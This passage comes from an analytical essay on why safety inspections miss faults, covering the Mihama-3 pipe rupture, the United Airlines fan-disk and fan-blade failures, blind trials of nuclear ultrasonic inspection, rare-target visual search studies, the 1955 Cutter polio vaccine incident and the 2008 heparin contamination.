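KEPCO already had a good formula for estimating how fast the wall would wear. In *a running report on the Mihama-3 accident*, an anti-nuclear academic's digest of Japanese news coverage, Hosokawa (2004) used that formula to calculate that such a wall would wear from 10 to 4.7 millimetres in 102,222 operating hours. At that rate, the wall would be just under 0.4 millimetres thick after 185,700 hours, the reactor's total on the day of the accident, and this prediction was almost exactly right. Hosokawa says the pipe was 13 years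 past its safe life, but KEPCO said it had never done the calculation because the pipe was not on the list.

### How the pipe stayed off the list

After a similar pipe burst at the Surry power station in the United States in 1986, KEPCO asked Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which had built the plant, to study wear in its secondary pipes. Mitsubishi's report did not include the section of pipe beyond a flow-measuring plate. KEPCO added that section to its inspection guidelines, issued in May 1990, and then hired Mitsubishi to carry out the inspections.

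The guidelines were therefore right about this pipe. But NISA found that nobody had explicitly told Mitsubishi to compare the existing inspection list with the new guidelines. Mitsubishi left the planning to one experienced employee with help from subcontractors, and the formal check on this person's work was ineffective. The lists for KEPCO's 11 reactors omitted 42 places that should have been included, three of them at Mihama Unit 3.

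Mitsubishi had corrected ten of the 42 by 1995 without telling KEPCO. In 1996 Nihon Arm, a KEPCO subsidiary, took over the work and the incomplete list. The contracts did not require either contractor to report missing items. Both treated the list as something that would grow over time. When they found a place nobody had inspected, they added it to the plan for the next inspection without asking why it had been missing or whether the same mistake existed elsewhere.

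KEPCO assumed that Mitsubishi had checked the piping diagrams against the guidelines, so it did not look for omissions itself. According to NISA, KEPCO mainly checked the finished inspection list and paid too little attention to the diagrams the list was based on, which did not always show changes to the pipes.

A section of pipe left off the inspection list can go unmeasured for decades. Inspectors can record a thickness for every item on the list and report that the programme is complete. If they miss a listed item, somebody may notice the blank or the overdue date, but an unlisted section has no row where either could appear. Rechecking the records will not reveal the omission, and neither will a random sample of them, because the sample comes from the same list. Finding it requires a second source, such as a diagram of the pipes or a walk through the building.

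In 2001 and 2002, Nihon Arm upgraded its software to show the estimated remaining life of each pipe on the diagrams, and discovered that many places in its inspection database were not on the diagrams. While correcting these mismatches between February and July 2003, it noticed that the section at Mihama was missing from both the diagrams and the database. It added the section to the plan for the next inspection, due to begin on 14 August 2004.

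### The same omission at other plants

Another company's reactor, Tsuruga Unit 2, had the same gap in its list. Hosokawa reports that the operator and Mitsubishi compared the inspection handbook with the piping map in December 2000 and found that the section was missing from the handbook. They began measuring it, and by September 2003 the wall had thinned from 12 millimetres to 7.2. The minimum allowed was 6.4, and the operator scheduled a replacement for December 2004.

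In 1996, staff at Tomari Unit 1, on the northern island of Hokkaido, found the inspection gap. The pipe wall there had worn from 10 millimetres to 7.4, and in 2000 the operator replaced the section with stainless steel, which resists this kind of wear. Existing instruments and knowledge of corrosion were enough to make both discoveries.

Nuke Info Tokyo's *Final Reports on Mihama-3 Accident* (2005), from the newsletter of a Japanese anti-nuclear group, adds that the omission had also been corrected at two of KEPCO's own reactors, Takahama Unit 4 and Mihama Unit 1. It criticises the official reports because none explains why those two were corrected and Mihama Unit 3 was not. According to NISA, contractors fixed each omission individually and told nobody. This explains how a reactor could be missed, but not why it was Mihama Unit 3.

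### What KEPCO knew

The official and critical accounts differ most over what KEPCO knew. In all of them, the company knew about the Surry accident, and its own guidelines listed this kind of pipe section for inspection. KEPCO told the regulator in its report that it had been unaware of the omissions.

Hosokawa records that the companies told conflicting stories in the weeks after the accident. Mitsubishi said it had advised ultrasonic tests of this piping in 1999 and 2000, after learning that pipes could wear faster beyond such plates than it had thought. Nihon Arm did not consider the matter urgent. It said it told KEPCO about the gaps in the list in 2003, which KEPCO denied. Hosokawa also reports that KEPCO had told local inspectors to expect the August 2004 inspection to last four months instead of the usual two, in case pipes needed replacing. This shows that KEPCO expected to find worn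 pipes, but not that it knew about this one.

KEPCO said in March 2005 that, after finding a thinned pipe at another reactor, Ohi Unit 1, in July 2004, it had noticed that nobody had inspected the section. Nuke Info Tokyo objects that KEPCO offered no evidence for this, and that the official reports never settled when the company found out. If KEPCO's statement is true, it is damaging, because the company knew this and was still running the reactor with the uninspected section in August.

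The critics also fault the guidelines, which according to Nuke Info Tokyo reduced the number of inspections. NISA compared the guidelines with thickness measurements from plants around the country and judged them broadly valid. Both may be right, since a shorter list can concentrate on the places with the most wear, but each omission from it then matters more. Hosokawa says that the ministry never reviewed the guidelines in detail, whereas NISA says that a government advisory committee examined them and confirmed their validity before leaving the inspections to the companies. NISA was not a neutral judge, because it belonged to that ministry and provided the secretariat for the investigation, but it did concede that the government's handling of secondary pipes needed to be reviewed.

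Hosokawa concludes that the accident would not have happened if KEPCO had taken the precautions used at Tsuruga and Tomari. That is probably right, although KEPCO did not always act when measurements showed a problem. From 1995 onwards, it kept 67 pipe sections in service after calculations gave them less than a year of remaining life, and 34 of those were already below the legal thickness. But those pipes were close to the limit, and it seems unlikely that KEPCO would have kept postponing action for 13 years.

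### Accidents and rules

An omission does the least harm when it is unrelated to the fault. If a clerk loses one page in a hundred from an inspection list at random, coverage falls by about 1 percent. The harm can be much greater when whatever determines what gets inspected is also related to where the fault is. At Devonport, shelf height determined both which bottles the testers took and which were sterile. This kept every contaminated bottle out of the sample without requiring a written rule or any intent to harm.

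KEPCO had meant to inspect the section at Mihama, but one person's work left it out. The omission was not random, because Mitsubishi had not inspected the sections beyond flow-measuring plates before 1990, and that practice carried over into the new lists. By Hosokawa's early account, Mitsubishi's checklist had about 6,000 items. If three had been left out at random, the chance that the most dangerous one was among them would have been about one in 2,000. The actual chance was much higher, because the old practice left out a type of place that was especially likely to wear.

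Other rules of this sort emerged after the accident. KEPCO told the regulator, NISA, that 11 sections missing from its lists were "virtually checked" because it had measured the same places at a twin reactor. NISA rejected this and ordered actual measurements. Even the two parallel pipes at Mihama Unit 3, which had the same design and age, wore differently. One had thinned to 1.8 millimetres, while the other thinned to 0.4 and burst. For pipes thought to wear little, the guidelines called for inspecting only about a quarter every ten years. NISA found this generally reasonable, but some of those pipes were thinning as fast as the ones on the priority list.

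Nuke Info Tokyo describes a worse practice, which it says NISA's report leaves out. Some companies, including Tokyo Electric and Tohoku Electric, measured the straight pipe near a bend and recorded the result as the thickness of the bend. Water wears bends faster than straight pipe, so this tended to make the bend look thicker than it was. Comparing the list with the piping diagrams could reveal the gap at Mihama, but it would not reveal this substitution, because the bend was on the list with a thickness recorded.

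## Faults that inspectors examined and missed

On 19 July 1989 a fan disk burst in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago. Debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could steer only by varying the power of the other two engines. They reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft broke up on landing, and 112 of the 296 people on board died.

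The disk from Flight 232 had passed six inspections in 17 years. According to the records, each one covered the whole disk, including the place where it cracked. Poor coverage explains why the faults at Devonport and Mihama were missed, but at the disk's last inspection the crack was in an area that the inspector had signed off as checked.

### The disk on Flight 232

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, traced the crack to a spot of abnormally hard metal that formed when the titanium was first melted. The crack grew a little with each flight.

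To find surface cracks in titanium, inspectors coat the part with a thin oil containing a fluorescent dye, which seeps into any crack. They clean the oil off the surface and apply a developer, which draws the remaining oil back out of the crack. The crack then glows under ultraviolet light.

The last of the six inspections took place in early 1988, 760 flights before the accident. According to NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the engine's manufacturer, General Electric, calculated that the crack was then almost half an inch (about 12 millimetres) long. A discoloured patch of about the same length on the crack's surface supported this figure, because NTSB concluded that the inspection process had caused the discolouration. Chemists also found compounds from the inspection fluid inside the crack, so the dye had gone in. NTSB judged that a proper inspection would very probably have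 found a crack of this size. By General Electric's calculations, the crack had been long enough to find at several earlier inspections too, although the unusual metal around it may have made it harder to see.

United suggested another explanation, that shot-peening could have squeezed the crack shut. The manufacturer had peened the disk, bombarding its surface with small pellets to compress it. Experts told the NTSB that peening a part before it cracks makes little difference. United then looked for peened engine parts with large cracks that the dye did not show, but found only parts with small ones.

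The NTSB could not establish what went wrong in the 1988 inspection, but it listed several possibilities. The inspector may have prepared the disk badly, or may not have turned it on its cable, leaving part of the central hole hidden. Loose developer powder may have fallen from the cable and covered the crack. Or the inspector may have looked only briefly at the hole, because indications usually appeared around the rim and rarely in the hole.

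If the inspector did not turn the disk, part of it went unexamined, and this was a failure of coverage. The record would have looked the same either way, because a stamp on the form certifies the whole disk. An estimate of the probability of detection has to allow for inspectors who do not look everywhere they are supposed to.

The NTSB found that United's programme met federal rules and was much like other airlines'. But inspectors mostly worked alone, with very little supervision, and the process had few safeguards against one person's mistake. The NTSB gave the probable cause as "inadequate consideration given to human factors limitations" in United's inspection and quality control. It recommended more automation and a check by a second person for critical parts such as fan disks.

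Two factory inspections in 1971 had also missed the hard spot. Ultrasound rarely shows such spots unless they contain cracks or holes. General Electric also etched the disk with acid to reveal flaws, but did so before machining it to its final shape. The NTSB concluded that etching the finished disk would have exposed the flaw.

The aviation industry recognised in the 1970s that titanium made by the process used for this disk had too many defects, and in the early 1980s it began changing to a better process. According to the FAA's *United Airlines Flight 232, N1819U*, a later review of the accident, disks made the old way stayed in service because people were confident that inspectors would find any crack in time.

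### Hollow fan blades

Dye can't reach a crack that starts inside a sealed part. Some Boeing 777s have Pratt & Whitney engines with hollow titanium fan blades, and in about 2005 Pratt & Whitney introduced thermal acoustic imaging to inspect them. Inspectors paint the blade with a heat-conducting coating and make it vibrate. The two sides of any crack rub together and warm up, and a heat-sensitive camera picks up the warm spot. A computer enhances the image, and an inspector decides what it shows.

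Many warm spots are harmless. Loose paint or grit inside the blade can cause them. The NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* describes an inspection room at the company's repair shop that had large windows, where the afternoon sun produced ghost images in summer. Workers also came in to cool off, because it was the only air-conditioned part of the shop, and the camera recorded their body heat.

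In February 2018 a blade broke on United Flight 1175 as it approached Honolulu, but the aircraft landed safely. In 2010 inspectors had found a small warm spot at the place where the crack began, and in 2015 they found a larger one there. Both times they attributed the spot to the paint and passed the blade. Bad paint could explain either finding alone, but it is a poor explanation for a spot that was in the same place five years later and had grown.

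The inspector who passed the blade in 2015 had worked for Pratt & Whitney for over 30 years, but had only about 40 hours of on-the-job training in thermal imaging, from a colleague with about the same amount. Qualifying in ultrasonic inspection takes 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600 hours of practice. Pratt & Whitney did not have to set such a standard for thermal imaging because it still classified the method as "new and emerging", even after inspecting more than 9,000 blades. When the company did offer a course, it kept both inspectors out of it so they could work through a backlog. The inspector said that engineers never told him whether the blades he had rejected were cracked. The NTSB blamed the accident on the classification and the lack of training it allowed, and listed the missing feedback as a contributing factor.

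Pratt & Whitney then reviewed its inspection records for all 9,606 blades. According to Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure*, about 300 blades were removed from service. The review also covered a blade that had shown two faint warm spots in 2016, which the inspector had attributed to camera noise or loose grit. The company's procedure called for repainting and retesting the blade or referring the images to a team, but the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2023) found no record of either. The reviewers in 2018 accepted the inspector's explanation, and the blade stayed in service.

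A fan blade on United Flight 328 broke in February 2021, a few minutes after the plane took off from Denver. The engine caught fire and large pieces of its casing fell on a suburb, but nobody was hurt. The crack had started very close to spots that an inspector had seen in images of the blade and judged harmless. Other reviewers had not corrected that judgment, perhaps because they had only the same faint images and already knew their colleague's opinion. A fresh test of the blade would have given them new evidence.

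### The time between inspections

Flight 328's blade had made 2,979 of the 6,500 flights allowed between inspections. Carbon contamination and a machining flaw had weakened the metal, so the blade cracked much earlier than a normal one would. The NTSB named the inadequate inspection and the long interval between inspections as contributing causes.

Inspectors can miss a crack because inspections are too far apart, as well as because their list of places to check is incomplete. From marks on the broken surface, investigators estimated that the crack had taken about 3,150 flights to grow from 1.6 to 5 millimetres. If inspectors can find a crack only during that period, and it is equally likely to begin at any point between inspections, then inspections every 6,500 flights have a 48 percent chance of catching it while it is growing (3,150/6,500). The rules now require thermal imaging every 1,000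 flights and ultrasonic inspection every 275, which give inspectors at least three and 11 chances respectively.

The new method probably matters more than the extra chances to find a crack, because ultrasound can detect cracks too small for thermal imaging. Between 2004 and January 2023, inspectors found 17 cracked blades of this type: seven by thermal imaging, one by a visual check, and nine by ultrasound in little more than a year. Ultrasound also gave false alarms, and six of the 15 suspect blades that engineers cut open had no confirmed crack.

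### Blind trials on reactor steel

These accidents do not show how often inspectors miss cracks, because nobody investigates the blades they correctly reject. Blind trials can measure this, and some of the largest have been in the nuclear industry. Organisers send the same specimens from team to team, and usually cut them up afterwards to confirm what flaws they contained.

The second phase of the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC) tested 50 teams from 15 countries in the early 1980s. The teams used ultrasound to search four heavy steel specimens, made to resemble parts of reactor vessels, which contained 120 defects. Crutzen, in *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test*, reports that smooth, sharp-edged cracks were the hardest to find. Fatigue produces cracks of this kind, and they threaten a vessel most. The blocks that teams used to set up their equipment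 contained rounder defects, such as trapped slag, so a team could pass its own equipment check and still be unable to find fatigue cracks reliably.

Detection also depended on the reporting rule. Many teams followed procedures based on the American code and reported an echo only if it was at least half as strong as a reference echo. Detection improved when they lowered this threshold to a fifth of the reference, but a lower threshold also produces more harmless indications to investigate. Some special procedures achieved nearly perfect results, but most of these needed highly qualified specialists and several weeks of data analysis. Crutzen also reports that some teams had practised mainly on artificial defects and "often did not believe the results shown by their own instrumentation" when they tried to measure a flaw.

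NRC's *A Comparison of Three Round Robin Studies on ISI Reliability…* (2003) reanalysed three trials on reactor pipes. The first tested American inspection companies before the regulator required inspectors to prove they could find the relevant kind of crack. The second was much smaller and was meant to check whether that requirement and better training had helped. The third was an international trial in a later phase of PISC. The table gives average detection rates, calculated from NRC's fitted curves, for cracks of three depths. Most of the pipe walls were 11 to 25 millimetres thick.

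| Trial | Teams | Flaws | 2 mm deep | 5 mm deep | 10 mm deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piping Inspection Round Robin, 1981–82 | 6 | 45 | 35% | 67% | 95% |
| Mini-Round Robin, mid-1980s | 9 | 15 | 66% | 82% | 95% |
| PISC pipe trial, 1989–90 | 23 | 26 | 64% | 87% | 98% |

Detection improved considerably over the decade, although the middle row is based on very few flaws and is the least certain. In the first trial, an average team missed a third of the cracks that went 5 millimetres into a wall about 14 millimetres thick. Those teams' depth measurements also had no significant relation to the true depths. Depth matters because an operator may leave a crack in place if inspectors report that it is shallow.

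Teams varied widely around these averages. In the third trial they fell into two groups, 13 above the average curve and ten below it. Most of the better teams recorded any echo that stood out from the background noise, while most of the others ignored echoes below a threshold of at least a fifth of the reference level. No single characteristic fully separated the two groups. In the first trial, the team that found the fewest cracks measured them most accurately, possibly because it reported only the obvious ones.

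Differences between cracks mattered just as much. NRC prints part of the third trial's results, covering ten teams and 15 flaws. Eight of the flaws were found by no team, six were found by all or nearly all of the teams that examined them, and one was found by two teams. The detection rate over the whole trial was higher than in this extract, but NRC's analysis showed that, in general, two cracks of the same depth could easily have detection rates of 20 and 80 percent.

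Repeating an inspection is much less useful when some cracks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of the cracks are hard to find, with a detection rate of 20 percent, and the other half are easy, with a rate of 80 percent. One inspection would find half of all the cracks on average. If every crack had a 50 percent chance of being found each time, three inspections would miss 12.5 percent of them (0.5³). In the mixed group, three inspections would miss about 51 percent of the hard cracks (0.8³) and 1 percent of the easy ones (0.2³), or 26 percent overall. Nearly all of the remaining cracks would be hard ones, so a fourth inspection by the same method would find only about a fifth of them.

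The comparison omits false calls (reports of a crack in sound metal) because the trials counted them differently. This is a serious gap because a team can raise its detection rate just by reporting more echoes as cracks. Without counts of false calls, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from skill.

### Trials on nickel alloys

Between November 2000 and March 2001, leaks were discovered in nickel-alloy nozzles on American reactors. The NRC joined organisations in Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Finland to test how well inspectors could find the kind of cracks that caused them. Their trial, the Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components (PINC), used 22 test blocks, three without cracks. Sixteen teams took part in the pipe-weld tests and eight in the nozzle tests.

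The teams' results varied greatly, even though the blocks were easier to inspect than real reactor parts. *Results of the Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components* (Cumblidge, Doctor and colleagues, 2010) reports that teams with formal qualifications generally found more cracks and made fewer false calls, so they did not find more merely by reporting more. The best method was eddy-current testing, which uses a coil to induce electric currents in the metal and detects where a crack disturbs them. It worked well only from the cracked side, which inspectors often cannot reach in a reactor. On the nozzles, a probe with a single crossed coil found most flaws with few false calls, but probes with an array of coils found fewer flaws and produced many more false calls.

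Two other nozzle results show that a single detection rate can mislead. One ultrasonic method found every flaw of ordinary difficulty but none of the difficult ones. A second method, which measures voltage across the surface, found half the fatigue and corrosion cracks but none of the cracks that had formed as a weld solidified. The second method made no false calls, so an operator who judged it by how often its alarms were right would have thought it excellent.

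Cumblidge and colleagues also estimated that these inspections would improve safety by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5 if done every ten years, and 1.3 to 2.1 if done every four. They used crack growth rates for stainless steel, so the figures for nickel alloys may differ. But even a good method improves safety little if cracks grow quickly and inspections are far apart.

A successor programme, PARENT, began in 2012 with Switzerland as an additional member. It kept experimental methods in a separate open trial and tested commercial inspection companies blind on 14 blocks: eight pipe welds, five nozzles and one repaired weld. Meyer and Heasler (2017), in *Results of Blind Testing for the Program to Assess the Reliability…*, used the results to compare inspection from inside and outside the pipe. Most of the cracks were artificial and the surfaces were close to ideal, but Meyer and Heasler argue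 that the ranking of methods should still hold in a real plant, even if the detection rates do not.

### Rare faults

PINC's inspectors had good reason to expect cracks, since 19 of the 22 blocks had them. Pratt & Whitney's inspectors, using thermal imaging, found only seven cracked blades in more than 9,000. Inspectors hardly ever saw an indication of a flaw in the central hole of Flight 232's type of disk. Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss targets more often when targets are rare.

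Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of the items they are looking for when those items are rare. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, a task designed to resemble X-ray baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

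Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues repeated the experiment with more realistic images of bags and found that the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves.

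In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped mammograms with known cancers into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, but only 12 percent when reading the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer. Another study that year found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

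An earlier study by David Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays between 2 and 28 percent and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. It measured how well the radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones, regardless of how much evidence they needed before reporting an abnormality. Wolfe's group found that rarity mainly makes people demand more evidence before they report something, so they miss more and raise fewer false alarms. Both findings can be true, in which case an inspector can be as skilled as ever and still miss more faults when faults are rare.

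The 30 percent figure does not apply directly to fan blades, because looking for a warm spot on one blade is a different task from searching a crowded picture. But if inspectors also miss more cracks when cracks are rare, blind trials may overstate how many they find in normal work. Even a trial that follows the Department of Defense guide has cracks at a quarter of its sites, while a repair shop may go years without seeing one.

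### What blind trials leave out

Inspectors in a trial know they are being tested, so they may look harder than usual, and they often have more time. In the PISC pipe trial, the organisers sent specimens to the teams' own premises for several weeks. Cumblidge and colleagues therefore treat PINC's detection rates as an upper bound on what the same methods would achieve in a plant. NRC says the same of the three pipe trials, partly because its analysis included only welds with good access.

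Field conditions do not always affect inspection results much. In the first pipe trial, some inspections took place in a laboratory and others in a confined space with the weld overhead, and the results did not differ significantly. They depended much more on whether the teams had to search for the crack through the weld.

Artificial cracks are another weakness of these trials, since real cracks can be tighter and more branched. Most of the 120 defects in the PISC vessel trial were artificial, although Crutzen reports that the smooth, sharp ones returned echoes much like those of real fatigue cracks. A trial's result also depends on which faults the organisers include. If PINC's organisers had left out cracks from weld solidification, the voltage method would have scored about 50 percent on the nozzles, and nobody would have learned from the trial that the method missed this whole class of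 flaw.

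## Tests that measured a stand-in for safety

Dye and ultrasound are meant to reveal the crack itself, but many other tests measure a stand-in, such as the damp that a house surveyor takes as a sign of rot. A laboratory can run such a test correctly, on a representative sample, and still pass a dangerous product, because the stand-in and the danger do not always occur together. This happened in 1955 with an American polio vaccine, for a reason its makers had not foreseen. It happened again in 2007 and 2008 with heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, probably because somebody had chosen an ingredient that would pass the test.

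### The straight line

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus that could no longer infect anyone but still prompted the body to make antibodies. Manufacturers grew each of the three types of poliovirus in monkey kidney tissue, filtered the fluid, and treated it with formaldehyde at body temperature for six days or more to inactivate the virus. Too little treatment would leave live virus in the vaccine, and too much would make it useless.

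Technicians could follow the process only at the start. At intervals they took half a cubic centimetre of fluid and found how far they could dilute it before it infected fewer than half of their tissue cultures. At first they could dilute it at least a millionfold, but after two or three days they could not dilute it at all. From then on there was too little virus for this method to measure, although the manufacturer still needed to know whether any was left.

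Salk filled the gap by predicting that the virus would keep declining at the rate seen in early measurements, a prediction that *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, 1956) later criticised in detail. On a logarithmic scale, those measurements fell on a straight line, meaning that the formaldehyde inactivated the same fraction of the remaining virus every hour. Chemists often see such lines when every particle is equally exposed to a plentiful chemical. In the paper's example, the virus falls to one infectious dose per half cubic centimetre after two and a half days. If the line continues, there is one dose in 125 million cubic centimetres by the sixth day. The government had released a total of 10.5 million cubic centimetres of vaccine by late April 1955, so on this reasoning the whole national supply would probably not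 have contained any infectious doses. Salk wrote that treating the fluid for three times as long as the line took to reach its baseline "guarantees absolute safety".

The slope of the line in the first days was therefore a stand-in for the absence of virus at the end.

### Why the line misled

Cornfield and colleagues worked through a case in which a tiny fraction of the virus is stuck inside scraps of kidney tissue, where the formaldehyde can't reach it. Their starting figures imply about one protected particle in 100 million. For two and a half days, the measurements are practically the same as for a safe batch. The concentration of infectious virus then levels off at one infectious dose per 50 cubic centimetres, however long the treatment lasts. Each injection was one cubic centimetre, so about one child in 50 would receive an infectious dose.

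The second imaginary batch has a visible bend in its early curve, which would worry a careful chemist, but after six days it has only a hundredth as much live virus as the first.

Real batches were also hard to judge. Cornfield and colleagues examined five successive lots from one manufacturer, made from 104 separately tested components. Twelve components still contained live virus when inactivation was supposed to be complete. They compared the early inactivation curves of these 12 with those of 17 components that had passed. Nearly all the curves bent upwards, so a straight line would have underestimated the remaining virus, but the curves of the failed components bent no more than the others. Measuring the early curve more precisely would not have helped identify the failures.

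According to Offit's *Companies, Courts and Cutter Case*, poor filtration had left cell debris in the fluid, and the debris had shielded the virus. Salk had reached the same explanation soon after the incident. The official investigation concluded that the virus had survived inactivation but could not find the exact reason, according to TIME's *Cutter Verdict*.

### The tests on the finished vaccine

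Manufacturers also tested the vaccine directly for live virus. According to UPI (1955), the rules that spring required them to put samples of each virus type in at least five tubes of living tissue and watch them for at least 14 days. After mixing the three types, they had to repeat the tissue tests and inject vaccine into the brains of at least 12 monkeys and the muscles of at least six others. UPI wrote that this procedure, if followed to the letter, "eliminates any possibility of live viruses slipping into" the vaccine.

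The samples were small. If each tube received half a cubic centimetre, the amount used to measure the curve, five tubes would test 2.5 cubic centimetres. A batch with one live particle per 50 cubic centimetres would pass 95 percent of the time, by the same arithmetic as for sterility tests. The rules adopted after the accident required testing 1,000 cubic centimetres of each single-type vaccine and another 1,500 of the mixture. At least 20 monkeys also received 2.5 cubic centimetres each, which added little to the volume tested.

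The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) says that small tests seemed adequate because the manufacturing process was supposed to guarantee safety. It adds that manufacturers had often found live virus after the date when the curve predicted none. The government's reviewers didn't see this evidence because they required records only for the lots that a manufacturer wanted to sell, not for those it discarded.

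A manufacturer's record of failed lots also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Cornfield and colleagues calculated that if 80 percent of a manufacturer's lots pass a test of 4,500 cubic centimetres, as many as five in every 100,000 cubic centimetres of the vaccine that passed could still contain live virus. They estimated that the vaccine prevented about 25 cases of paralysis per 100,000 children in an epidemic year, so even this rate would be worrying if every live particle caused the disease, though they thought that very unlikely.

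Tissue culture is itself a stand-in, because a virus that fails to grow in a tube might still grow in a child. One critic suggested that formaldehyde could harden the protein around a virus particle, so that it couldn't infect cells in a tube but could infect a person once enzymes in the body dissolved the coating. Cornfield and colleagues knew of no evidence for or against this idea. After the accident, laboratories retested 16 of the 17 lots from Cutter Laboratories, which had made the vaccine responsible, using just under six litres in tissue culture and hundreds of monkeys. All six lots linked to unusual numbers of polio cases tested positive in tissue culture, monkeys or both. The main weakness of the tests on the finished vaccine was therefore probably that they were too small.

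### What the Cutter vaccine did

The government licensed six manufacturers of polio vaccine on 12 April 1955 and released the first lots within a day. By 26 April it had heard of six children who had caught polio after receiving Cutter's vaccine, and Cutter recalled the vaccine the next day. Roughly 400,000 people had received it (the Public Health Service's June report gives 409,000, and its August report 401,000).

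Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall (1956), in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases, of which 158 were paralytic, and 11 deaths. More than half of the patients had never had the vaccine and had caught the virus from someone who had, or from a further contact. Other counts differ:

| Source | Vaccinated people | Their contacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service, June 1955 | 69 | 35 | 104 |
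| TIME, on the August 1955 report | 79 | 90 | 169 |
| Langmuir and colleagues | 79 | 125 | 204 |
| *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* | 94 | 126 family, 40 others | 260 |

The June figures are lower mainly because people were still falling ill. Langmuir and colleagues called their count provisional. They left out vaccinated people who fell ill after May and family members who fell ill after mid-June, and reporting of cases in the wider community stopped in August. Offit reports 200 people permanently paralysed, ten deaths and 70,000 mild infections. The 70,000 includes people whom no doctor would have reported as polio cases, so it does not conflict with the other figures.

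The evidence linking the paralysis to the vaccine is very strong. In 40 of the 61 vaccinated people who were paralysed, the paralysis began in the limb that had received the injection. The risk also varied between lots. Two lots used in Idaho and elsewhere led to 152 cases per 100,000 injections. Most of the other lots used in school clinics led to between 12 and 15 cases per 100,000, and two led to none.

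When two of the children's families sued, the jury found that Cutter had not been negligent. According to TIME's *Cutter in Court*, the vote was 10 to 2, after evidence that the testing methods were more to blame than the firm. The jury still awarded damages because the vaccine had contained live virus, and California's District Court of Appeal upheld the award. Its judgment, *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), notes that Cutter's leaflet told doctors the vaccine met the government's "requirements"; the government's own phrase was "minimum requirements".

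### Heparin

Doctors give heparin, which is made from pig intestines, to many patients, including those about to undergo dialysis or heart surgery. In early January 2008, American health officials began to receive reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. Officials suspected heparin from Baxter Healthcare within about two days, according to *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. By the end of the month, FDA had traced the heparin's active ingredient to a plant in China.

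The US Pharmacopeia publishes the standard that heparin must meet and the methods for testing it. The main test at the time compared how well a sample and a reference sample stopped sheep plasma from clotting. The result measured the drug's potency and was also much of the evidence that the drug was heparin. The other identity checks were simple, and a close chemical relative could pass them.

The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), which resembles heparin and also slows clotting, although less strongly. Chemists can make it by attaching extra sulfate groups to chondroitin sulfate, a cheap material from animal cartilage that is sold as a supplement for sore joints. The potency standard at the time set only a minimum, 140 units of activity per milligram, so heparin mixed with a weaker ingredient could still pass. Suppose that genuine heparin has 180 units per milligram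 and OSCS has 30. A mixture of four parts heparin and one part OSCS has 150, so it passes. The test result is accurate, since the mixture does prevent clotting that well.

Two methods that examine the molecules themselves exposed the contaminant. In nuclear magnetic resonance, a chemist puts the sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies that its hydrogen atoms absorb. These frequencies depend on the surrounding atoms, so OSCS adds a peak that pure heparin lacks. In capillary electrophoresis, an electric field pulls the molecules along a very thin tube, and OSCS separates from heparin because it carries more charge. With these screening tests, chemists could see that the drug contained something foreign before they knew what it was. FDA published the tests in early March 2008 and identified the contaminant in the middle of the month.

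FDA should have inspected the plant, Changzhou SPL, before allowing Baxter to use its heparin in 2004. Staff confused the plant with a similarly named Chinese plant that FDA had already inspected, so they did not inspect it. Inspectors who visited in February 2008 found that the plant did too little to check its suppliers and their crude heparin. An earlier visit might have revealed this weakness, but probably not the OSCS. The contaminant seems to have entered the supply chain before the crude heparin reached Changzhou, and inspectors relying on the official tests would have seen passing results.

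### Harm and intent

There is good evidence that OSCS caused the allergic reactions. Researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, led by D. B. Blossom, reviewed 152 reactions in dialysis patients. They knew which lot the patient had received in 54 of these, and in 52 the lot was contaminated. Kishimoto and colleagues showed in 2008 that OSCS triggers a chain of reactions in blood that produces bradykinin, which lowers blood pressure. When they gave pigs laboratory-made OSCS, the animals' blood pressure fell. These findings are hard to explain if OSCS was not the cause, although Chinese officials disputed at the time that it was.

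The number of deaths is much less certain. GAO examined 94 death reports that FDA had included in its analyses, and FDA could not link any of them to contaminated heparin. Many heparin patients are seriously ill, the reports were often incomplete, and a report shows only that somebody died after receiving the drug. News stories that treat such totals as a death toll go beyond the evidence. But the contaminant may still have killed some patients, since a sudden fall in blood pressure can kill a sick person.

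Intent is also unproven. FDA officials believe somebody added OSCS for money, and circumstantial evidence supports this. OSCS does not occur in animals in this form, so it could not have come from a badly cleaned pig intestine. It cost far less than heparin, which disease among Chinese pigs had made scarce. But FDA never found the original source, and nobody has shown who added OSCS, whether they chose it to pass the potency test, or whether they knew it was dangerous.

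### Passing by accident and passing by design

Live virus survived in Cutter's vaccine for reasons unrelated to the test. If the early curve had been wrong about one lot in 50, a manufacturer could have discovered this by following many lots to the end, and allowed for it. Past results are useful evidence about a stand-in that fails by accident, provided that someone keeps the records of failures too.

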